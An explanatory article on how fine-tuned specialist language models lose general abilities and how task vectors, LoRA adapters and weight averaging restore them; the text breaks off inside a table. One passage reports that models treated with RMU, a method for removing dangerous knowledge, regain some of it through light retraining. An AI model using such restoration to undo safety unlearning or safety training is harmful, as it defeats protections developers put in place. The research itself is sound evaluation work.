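# Restoring capabilities to specialized language models with task vectors, adapters and model merging

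## What fine-tuning changes in a model, and how weights can be added and subtracted

A specialized language model is a general model trained further for one domain or job, such as reviewing contracts, writing code or answering in Tibetan. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually makes the model better at its job but worse at other things it could do before, such as following unfamiliar instructions, solving maths problems or refusing dangerous requests. Researchers usually call this loss forgetting, and reversing it often takes little computation. Since 2022 they have restored abilities by adding, subtracting or averaging the numbers that make up the models, sometimes with no training. They have also done it by training a small attachment, called an adapter, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

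Developers of specialized models want to restore general abilities by adding or subtracting weights because it saves them a second round of training. The method also matters for oversight. A company may describe its contract reviewer as a narrow tool, and a regulator may be inclined to treat it as one, but that description is accurate only to the extent that the narrow skill is separate from the model's general abilities.

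### A model as a list of numbers

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by putting the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Two models with the same architecture run the same calculation and differ only in their weights, so for arithmetic each model can be treated as a list of weights in a fixed order, written $\theta$. The weights are arranged in matrices, with several in each layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted a batch of examples.

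Developers train language models in stages. The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full record of its training by releasing the saved weights from every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents. The resulting pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Three more stages turn it into an assistant: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For the largest reasoning model, the first three stages took about 47 days and the last three about nine.

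A specialist has one more stage on top. Its base may be the raw pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one, and the difference matters. A specialist tuned from a raw model never had the instruction following that its users may miss, so somebody has to bring it in from outside. With an instruction-tuned base, each stage is a change to the same list:

$$\theta_{\text{specialized}} = \theta_{\text{raw}} + \Delta_{\text{instruct}} + \Delta_{\text{special}}$$

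Each $\Delta$ has one entry for every weight in the model, recording how much that weight changed. This is true by definition, but experiments are needed to show that a $\Delta$ taken from one sum still has its effect when added to another.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how far the weights moved in seven pairs of raw and instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. The change was between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, nearly all of the change came from training on example answers (9.8%), and the two later stages added under half a percent each. Alibaba's developers trained three maths and code specialists in the Qwen2.5 family on far more data. Those models moved by about as much as the weights' own size, so "a general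 model plus a small adjustment" describes them poorly.

The amount of training in each stage matters more than the order of the stages. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports on a model that was further pretrained on Tibetan and then instruction-tuned. The average layer ended 2.33 units from where it began, but instruction tuning alone moved it only 0.358 units. The changes are also spread across most of the model. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of the weights had changed in every fine-tuned variant of Qwen3-14B it examined.

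Even a small change to a model's weights can have a large effect, which depends on the direction of the change. Altaf tested this on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which scores 59.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Adding random numbers to the weights, matched in size to the change made by the model's actual post-training, cut the score to between 4% and 6%. The actual post-training change raised it to 64.5%.

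### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference its usual name. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights that training started from:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

The rule for using it is just as short:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\tau$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out examples. If the old weights are the ones fine-tuning started from, $\lambda = 1$ gives exactly the fine-tuned model and $\lambda = 0$ leaves the weights unchanged. The old weights can also belong to another model, which is the more interesting case.

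A toy model with four weights is enough to show how weights are added and subtracted. Suppose two people fine-tune copies of the same raw model, one copy to follow instructions and the other for legal text.

| | Weights |
|---|---|
| Raw model | (1.0, 2.0, −0.5, 0.8) |
| Instruction-tuned model | (1.2, 2.0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Legal model | (1.0, 2.4, −0.4, 0.8) |
| Instruction vector | (0.2, 0, 0, −0.3) |
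| Legal vector | (0, 0.4, 0.1, 0) |

Adding the instruction vector to the legal model gives (1.2, 2.4, −0.4, 0.5). With a coefficient of 0.5 on the vector, the result is (1.1, 2.4, −0.4, 0.65). The combined model is meant to know law and follow instructions, though nobody has trained it to do both.

*Negation* subtracts the legal vector from the raw model, which gives (1.0, 1.6, −0.6, 0.8). This moves the raw model's weights in the direction opposite to legal training, whereas undoing that training would only restore the raw model. The result should therefore be worse at law than the raw model.

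Task vectors can be combined by analogy. If A is to B as C is to D, and there is no data for D, then $\tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A)$ can stand in for D's task vector. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) uses this to read real handwriting when only computer-generated samples of the target script are available. Suppose the vector for computer-generated English script (A) is (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for real English script (B) is (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0). Their difference, (0, 0.3, 0, 0), represents the change from computer-generated to real script. If the vector for computer-generated Portuguese (C) is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), adding this difference gives an estimate of (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0) for real Portuguese (D).

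The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because the instruction and legal vectors change different positions. With 98% of the weights changing, real vectors overlap almost everywhere and can interfere. But vectors that change the same weights don't necessarily conflict. Ilharco and colleagues compared vectors from different image-classification tasks and found most of them close to orthogonal, meaning that moving along one causes almost no movement along the other.

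There is a partial explanation of why sums work. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, starts from the simplest possible fine-tuning: a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset. The task vector for task A is then $-\eta\nabla L_A(\theta_{\text{start}})$, where $L_A$ is the loss on that task and $\eta$ is the step size. Add the vector for task B and the sum is

$$-\eta\nabla L_A(\theta_{\text{start}}) - \eta\nabla L_B(\theta_{\text{start}}) = -\eta\nabla(L_A + L_B)(\theta_{\text{start}})$$

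which is precisely the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. From the second step on, the two separate runs compute their gradients at different places and the equality fails, by an amount of order $\eta^2$ that depends on how sharply the loss curves. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. So the argument makes addition a sensible thing to try, but it does not explain why addition survives as well as it does after long training, and *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) still calls the mechanism poorly understood.

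The method has had two conditions from the beginning. The models must share an architecture so that their lists of weights line up, and in all of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments they also shared a starting point. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) rank a shared starting point as the most important factor behind linear connectivity, meaning that models on the straight line between two sets of weights still work.

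In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, already an old model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training the original model on non-toxic comments reduced the toxic share less, to 1.8%. Training it to raise its loss on toxic text removed the toxicity but made the model unusable.

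The control, a random vector of the same size, had no effect, with 4.8% of outputs toxic and a perplexity of 16.4. Altaf's random change, however, wrecked a model. The most likely reason for the difference is that a short fine-tuning run on comments changes the weights much less than a modern post-training pipeline does, though neither paper tests this.

Altaf's work also illustrates the effect of the coefficient. Shrinking the whole post-training change of Qwen3-0.6B to about 0.75 of its size raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 62.3% to 65.8%. The same edit lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 25.9% to 22.9%, a drop barely small enough to be due to chance. The released strength was therefore not the best for school maths, but a strength that improves maths may worsen results on other tasks.

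### LoRA: a change made of two thin matrices

A full task vector is as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the change much smaller by restricting its form. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where $r$ is the rank. (Some writers swap the letters and call the product $AB$.) This leaves $(m+n)r$ numbers to train instead of $mn$ (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The product $BA$ is still a full 4096 by 4096 matrix and can change every entry of $W$, but not independently, because every row of $BA$ is a linear combination of the 16 rows of $A$.

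Training begins with $B$ at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes $B$. A fixed scaling factor in front of $BA$ acts much like the coefficient. After training, an operator can compute $W + BA$ once and store the result, which runs exactly as fast as the original, and can subtract $BA$ later to recover $W$. Alternatively, the operator can keep the adapter as a separate file to load and swap as needed. In 2021 the appeal was mostly storage. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

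Since $W' - W = BA$, a LoRA adapter is a task vector with limited rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. The adapter must cover all the layers; adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues did, works clearly worse. For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough, which the company explains with a rough calculation. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per right-or-wrong verdict, amount to 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters in which to store them.

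*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, even when they score equally. Altaf's measurements suggest part of the reason. Full fine-tuning produces a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, which holds most of the change. A low-rank adapter has too few directions to reproduce that tail. Two changes that work equally well in the model they came from may therefore behave differently when added to another.

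### Three operations that go by the name of restoring

Papers use "restore" and "recover" for procedures that have little in common beyond the outcome.

The simplest is to move the specialized model part of the way back towards its base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{specialized}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Moving the toy legal model halfway back to its base gives (1.0, 2.2, −0.45, 0.8). This subtracts half of the legal vector and adds nothing, so the model probably loses some of its legal skill. Crisostomi cites a language model for bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds, whose developers recovered its instruction following by merging it with its base.

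A specialist can also gain an ability by adding a weight change taken from another model, as when the legal model above received the instruction vector. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) describes work that treats such weight differences as "patches", which carry instruction following or other skills between compatible models without full fine-tuning. The specialist may never have had the ability before, so "restoring" is not always the accurate term.

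Another option is to attach newly trained weights, usually a LoRA adapter on the frozen specialist. This requires examples and at least a short training run, so the restored ability could have come from the new examples.

A restoration works if the lost ability returns on a fair test and the specialist keeps its own skill. Even then, the ability may have been either suppressed (still stored in the weights but no longer used) or erased. Success alone doesn't show which, because the base model, the donor or the new training data could each have supplied what the specialist lacked. The best evidence for suppression would be a change that is too small to contain the ability but restores it in the specialist, and that fails to produce it in a similar model that never had it.

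*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect suppression to be common. It examines the points in a text where a model trained by reinforcement learning differs most from its base model. Under one training recipe, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens at those points had a probability below 1% in the base model. Under another, almost none did. Training had mostly reordered options that were already plausible under the base model. These results come from reinforcement learning on maths, which changes the weights very little, and may not carry over to specialists whose weights have changed by as much as their own size.

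## Measuring what a specialized model has lost

Before restoring anything, a developer has to find out which abilities the specialized model lost. The developer can do this by giving it and the base model the same questions, with the same prompts and settings, and comparing their answers one question at a time. Comparing their benchmark averages is a poor alternative. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) call the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share whose answers go from wrong to right "backward transfer".

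What a specialist has lost has to be measured against its own base model. If that base was a raw pretrained model, comparing the specialist with an instruction-tuned sibling shows what it lacks, which may include capabilities the base never had.

### Why averages hide the change

The change in average accuracy equals backward transfer (wrong answers that become right) minus forgetting (right answers that become wrong). If 15 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 14 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point although 29 answers have changed, and the gains don't help a user who needed one of the 15 lost answers. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by pretraining a base Qwen2.5 model further on code. On the questions that Harmon and colleagues group as "culture", its forgetting was 10.9% and its backward transfer was 10.0%, so its average accuracy barely changed.

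Researchers who compress models, for instance by storing each weight in fewer bits, found earlier that accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

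### Subtracting lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests some flips mean nothing, because a model can guess right once and wrong the next time. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones. If accuracy before training was $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$, lucky guesses made up $(1-\bar a_{\text{pre}})/(k-1)$ of all questions. Multiplying that by the share of wrong answers after training gives the flips to expect from chance, which they subtract from the raw forgetting $F$:

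$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and 10% of answers go from right to wrong. Lucky guesses made up 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the original answers. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate afterwards gives 2%, so adjusted forgetting is 10% − 2% = 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for these accuracies, which does not follow from their formula.) The correction for backward transfer subtracts the same 2%.

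The adjustment is probably too small, because it gives questions the model originally guessed right the same chance of going wrong later as any other question. If the model is still guessing at those questions, it will miss three quarters of them. Chance alone would then turn 5% of all answers from right to wrong, instead of 2%, and adjusted forgetting would also be 5%.

Two other kinds of noise need their own controls. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so running the base model twice shows how many answers change without any training. Training also gives different results from run to run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or the training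 recipe.

The number of questions matters most when a developer wants to claim that nothing was lost. Singh gives the requirement for showing that two models' accuracies lie within a margin $m$ of each other, when a share $p_d$ of answers flips in either direction:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true difference is zero. With a margin of two points and 12% of answers flipping, the typical rate in Singh's collection, the test requires about 1,855 questions. Comparing answers question by question also requires fewer questions than treating the two runs as unrelated samples, which would take 7,722.

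### What each kind of training costs

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The ranges below are adjusted for chance and averaged over subject categories.

| Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining of a raw model on code or maths | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning of a raw model, general or code | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
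| Reasoning training, from a raw model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Most of these losses are moderate, and larger models usually lost less. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder lost 13.0% of answers to instruction tuning, and the 32-billion-weight version lost 8.4%. When models were trained on a lot of data, the losses depended heavily on the model and the training mix. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a broad mix, lost 2.9%, while two models that Nvidia trained to reason about code lost 14.9% and 17.7%.

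The category averages need careful interpretation. "Culture" shows some of the worst losses, up to 49.9% for the maths model OpenMath2, but it contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. It has the same weight in the average as science and technology, which covers two dozen subjects.

Some of the apparent forgetting is also a failure to answer in the expected form. A coder model asked who was president of the United States may respond and then append code, often with the answer inside the code, where the scoring program cannot easily find it. Harmon and colleagues saw large apparent losses when they gave these models a bare question in chat format, and much smaller ones when the prompt included a few worked examples. The Nvidia code models also sometimes put their answers in Python, so their figures of 14.9% and 17.7% probably overstate what they lost.

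### Telling suppressed abilities from erased ones

A wrong answer therefore does not show that the model has lost the ability. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) made an early case for this. As Harmon and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it is facing but leaves the ability in place. A model fine-tuned to review contracts might, for example, treat a request for a summary as a request to flag risky clauses. A prompt that makes the task clearer should then let the model use the ability again.

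Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested a similar idea on invented facts. They taught a new model about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 more. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and the same procedure recovered 96% even at the end of the new training. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so the model must still have stored them.

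A developer can look for suppression in a real specialist with a few tests, starting with the cheapest.

**Reading the failed answers** catches errors in the scoring. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scorer misread Greek numbers, for example reading 114.200 (114,200 in English notation) as 114.2. On maths, their Greek version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 83.3% against the base model's 92.9%. Among answers that ended with the requested line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. The gap nearly disappears, which suggests a formatting problem, although the second comparison may leave out harder questions. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's outputs, its GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

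**Changing the answer format.** All 12 of the fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared did worse on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the prompt asked for a single letter instead of written reasoning, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The same change made the logic test useless, because the base model's score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A new format therefore has to work on the base model before researchers can use it to test the specialized one.

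**Adding examples or changing the prompt.** Few-shot prompts, which include several solved examples, helped the coder models above. They suit tests of knowledge and maths better than tests of refusals or truthfulness, where examples would steer the behavior being measured. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding meaningless text, found by a search program, to the instruction recovered about 90% of the answers that models had got right before training and wrong after it. Some of the searches targeted the correct answer, so the added text may have supplied part of it. Running the same search on a model that never had the ability would show how much the text contributes.

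**Retraining without the answers.** Zheng and colleagues' split between training and test questions is the essential control. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar test for models from which developers have tried to remove a topic. The models train for two passes on paragraphs about the topic that omit the test answers, and any recovery counts as evidence that their knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

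Whether an ability counts as erased or only suppressed can depend on the test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as erased if no prompt brings it back, even though light fine-tuning may recover some of it. By that standard, RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge, erases what it targets, but models treated with RMU regained some accuracy in the retraining test. If "suppressed" means still stored in the weights, retraining is the better test, and failing to find a prompt that restores the ability is weak evidence that it was erased.

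Suppression can also turn into erasure as training goes on. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. Until about step 100, putting French back into the training data restored the ability immediately, but afterwards relearning was much weaker. In experiments on an artificial grammar, the time until suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time until erasure was inversely proportional to its square, so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned existing code models, they saw the same separation only in some cases. The step counts therefore can't be used to predict when erasure happens in large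 specialists, but the results are a reason to expect more of it after long training.

More direct evidence comes from the weights of OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on new facts about real products, and its recall of older, unrelated facts fell and stayed low. They then removed the single strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the older facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. One direction per matrix is unlikely to have held separate changes to so many facts, so most of them were probably still stored. The edit did not reverse a slower loss of individual facts.

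### Losses that knowledge tests miss

Knowledge and maths scores cover only part of what users notice. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, divide a model's abilities into three groups:

- *CAN* covers what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- *WILL* covers what it does by default, including what it refuses and how much it writes.
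- *HOW* covers whether it carries out instructions properly, for example by keeping to a format, using tools or remembering earlier turns.

Researchers fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material mixed with general data. The legal version of Qwen3 Next 80B lost 16.4% of its multilingual performance, even though its scores on two standard tests rose, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and 0.7% on IFEval (instruction following). Training on example answers did the most harm. In the legal tests, it cut the Llama models' instruction-following scores by 13.5% on average and the Gemma models' scores for attempting incomplete requests by 54.9%. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the Llama loss to 1.7%.

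All these percentages are relative to the original model's score. Not every change is a loss; a law firm, for example, may want shorter answers. CapTrack also compares averages, so it can miss answers that flip between right and wrong when the flips cancel out. It would help developers to count the flips within each group.

The groups correspond only roughly to suppressed and erased abilities. A large fall in WILL or HOW scores with stable CAN scores suggests that the model can still do the work but no longer does it as asked. A fall in CAN scores is harder to interpret, because no fixed benchmark prompt is ideal for every model.

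### A short test list

CapTrack's benchmarks cover most of what a basic check needs. The developer should run the same benchmarks on the base model, the specialized model and, later, the restored model, and save every answer.

| Ability | Suitable tests | What to look for in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | IFEval, FollowBench | Which constraints the model breaks |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, PopQA | Right answers in the wrong form |
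| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | Missing final answers and misread numbers |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | Working code that surrounding text hides from the scorer |
| Refusals | HarmBench for dangerous requests, ordinary GSM8K questions for harmless ones | Compliance with dangerous requests and refusal of harmless ones |
| The specialist task | Unseen cases from the specialist's own job | Cases the specialist got right and the restored model gets wrong |

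## Mixing a specialized model back with its base

When tests show that a specialist has lost something its base could do, the cheapest repair to try is a weighted average of the two models. It requires no training, and no data beyond the questions for testing the result. With $\alpha$ as the specialist's share, the mixture is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{specialized}}$$

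This is the earlier formula for moving a specialist part of the way back toward the base, with $\alpha = 1 - \lambda$, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the specialist and $\alpha = 0$ gives the base. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method for image models in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021) and called it WiSE-FT, a name researchers still use. Crisostomi describes mixing with the base to recover lost skills as common but less systematically studied than other kinds of merging.

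Averaging a specialized model with its base can restore only capabilities the base has, so it restores instruction following only if the base was instruction-tuned, as it was in nearly all the cases below.

### Why a mixture can keep most of both models

Every step towards the base undoes some of the specialist's training, but an idealized calculation suggests that a mixture can recover much of the lost general ability while giving up little of the specialist skill. Suppose that the loss on general tasks is lowest at the base, that the loss on the specialist task is lowest at the specialist, and that each rises with the square of the distance along the line between them. A mixture that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the base to the specialist then has $\alpha^2$ of the general damage and gives up $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the specialist's gain. At $\alpha = 0.7$, it repairs 51% of the damage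 and gives up 9% of the gain. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it repairs three quarters of the damage and keeps three quarters of the gain.

Real loss curves may not have this shape, especially when the two models are far apart. Test scores can also drop suddenly where the loss rises smoothly. The calculation is therefore a reason to try mixing, but it doesn't predict the result.

For a specialist trained with LoRA, mixing is even simpler. Each adapted matrix is $W + BA$, and averaging it with the base's $W$ gives

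$$\begin{aligned}(1-\alpha)W + \alpha(W + BA) &= W - \alpha W + \alpha W + \alpha BA\\ &= W + \alpha BA\end{aligned}$$

Mixing a LoRA specialist with its base is therefore the same as lowering the adapter's multiplier. An operator who has kept the adapter as a separate file can set the multiplier when loading the model and change it later. The multiplier has to apply to the product $BA$, because halving both $B$ and $A$ would leave only a quarter of the change.

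### NatureLM-audio

*Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi et al., 2025) applies this shortcut to NatureLM-audio, a model that identifies animals from recordings. Its developers had connected an audio encoder to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a LoRA adapter for about two million steps, mostly on animal sounds.

The specialized model did well on requests that resembled its training data. It was right 60–80% of the time when asked for either the common or the scientific name of a species. When asked for both names, it was right on only 6% of recordings in Watkins, a collection of marine mammal sounds, and 12% in CBI, a collection of bird sounds. Some of its answers gave only the scientific name, and others described courtship behavior. Small changes to the prompt also mattered in a test where the model had to judge how many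 zebra finches were in a recording. Its score fell from 66% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when Marincione and colleagues reversed the order of the options or removed them.

Reducing the adapter's strength to about 0.7 raised accuracy on the two-name request from 6% to 45% on Watkins and from 12% to 63% on CBI. But accuracy on the single-name requests fell steadily as the adapter got weaker, and below about 0.5, accuracy on the two-name request collapsed as well.

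The collapse makes sense because the request requires two abilities at once. The model has to recognize the animal, which it does with some probability $R(\alpha)$, and it has to answer in the form requested, with probability $F(\alpha)$. If the two are roughly independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}(\alpha) \approx R(\alpha)\,F(\alpha)$$

As $\alpha$ rises, recognition improves but instruction following gets worse. At $\alpha = 1$ the model recognizes most animals but seldom gives both names. Near $\alpha = 0$ it should understand the request well, but the base Llama was never trained to interpret the audio encoder's output, and most of what the specialized model learned about doing so is in the adapter. The product $RF$ is highest at an intermediate $\alpha$, where weakening the adapter slightly more would reduce $R$ by the same percentage as it increased $F$.

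Scoring may account for a small part of the collapse. At low settings the model tended to answer in a full sentence. Marincione and colleagues removed the standard wording around the answer before comparing it with the species names, but a correct answer with less usual wording could still have counted as wrong.

The best setting depends on how much of each ability a task requires. In one test, the model had to identify 40 species from families absent from its training, with all 40 names listed in the prompt. Mixing raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, from 0.09 to 0.28, still poor on a scale of 0 to 1. To find out why the score had improved, the researchers cut the list to the two most common species, a bird called the spotted elachura and Dall's porpoise. At settings from 0.6 to 1.0, the model rarely confused the two but often named an animal that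 wasn't on the list. Those answers disappeared as the adapter got weaker, and the best setting was about 0.4. Telling a bird from a porpoise takes little expertise, so a setting closer to the base model works better. Naming a whale or a bird without a list takes more expertise, which fits that task's higher optimum of 0.7.

Marincione and colleagues recommend a coefficient of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. They don't describe using separate data to choose it, so their best scores are probably a little too high. This bias is far too small to explain jumps from 6% to 45%, but the F1 result is based on only 425 recordings. Mixing also didn't produce an ability that neither parent had. Adding example recordings to the prompt didn't consistently help at any setting, and neither parent had been trained on prompts containing several recordings.

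### Mixing before training is finished

Developers can also merge partway through training and let later stages repair whatever the merge damaged. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters did this with Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B, which was already an instruction-tuned reasoning model. The company first adjusted the model's values, then continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens of legal, tax, news and general text. This added knowledge but eroded what the model had learned in its original post-training. The company therefore averaged the model's weights with those from just before the continued pretraining, then moved on to preference training and reinforcement learning.

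The paper compared this with gentler training using LoRA, lower learning rates or shorter runs. Each reduced the damage but also reduced the gain in the target domain by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the resulting models did better on either general or specialist tests than a model that had skipped the continued pretraining.

Merging did better. Chen and colleagues trained models at four learning rates, from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$, and on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They mixed each trained model with its predecessor in ratios from 1:9 up to the undiluted trained model, and gave every mixture the same amount of post-training. Heavy training followed by keeping only a small share of the trained weights gave the best results, outperforming the gentler alternatives on both general and specialist tests.

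The finished large model averages 78.4 on legal tests and 76.7 on general ones, compared with 73.3 and 73.5 for the original Qwen. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. These scores reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't isolate the effect of the merge. The sweep is better evidence of that effect because the post-training budget was the same for every merge tested.

Merging at the end of training can be too late. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues at Google (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B to recommend products by predicting the code of a shopper's next item from the codes of previous ones. The model's average on eight language and reasoning benchmarks fell from 35.7% to 15.5%, about the level of guessing, and nearly all of the loss came in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps. They then tried WiSE-FT with a range of ratios, but no mixture was good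 at both language and recommendation.

Their solution, ORBIT, averages the model with its base repeatedly during training. It works as follows:

1. After each training step, count the share of weights whose sign (positive or negative) differs from the original model's.
2. If the share is above a limit, such as 0.7%, replace every weight with the midpoint between its current and original values.
3. Continue training from there.

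Each averaging step is an interpolation with $\alpha = 0.5$, so $k$ steps in a row would leave $1/2^k$ of the change. One step may not restore a weight's original sign. If a weight started at 0.1 and is now −0.3, the midpoint is −0.1, which is still negative. The method would then average again, though one step was always enough in the experiments.

These are the results for sports and outdoor products. Soup-to-Go is an earlier method that averages at fixed intervals.

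| Model | Language average (%) | Correct product in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 1B | 35.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary recommender | 15.5 | 3.76 |
| Soup-to-Go, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.15 |
| ORBIT, limit of 0.75% | 29.0 | 2.58 |

ORBIT kept about two thirds of the language ability that ordinary training destroyed and about two thirds of the recommendation ability. This is an improvement, but a shop might not accept losing a third of its recommender's accuracy.

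The benefit of monitoring the distance is less clear. With the larger Gemma 3 4B, ORBIT and Soup-to-Go were nearly tied, at 47.9% and 48.1% on language and 2.58% and 2.54% on recommendation. Frequent averaging seems to matter more than using distance to decide when to average. The learning rates also differed, with the ordinary recommender trained at a peak of 0.02 and the two averaging methods at a constant 0.001. Some of the averaging methods' advantage may come from smaller steps, and mixing at the end might have worked better on a recommender trained at the lower rate.

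### Where mixing fails

Harmon and colleagues tested mixing on three specialized models with 7 billion weights each and concluded that it does not reliably reduce forgetting. Two of the three, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, are reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, after subtracting estimated lucky guesses. It shows ranges for OpenThinker3 and its base, apparently because the two comparisons used slightly different questions.

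| Specialist | Base alone | Specialist alone | 20% base | 80% base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 66.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
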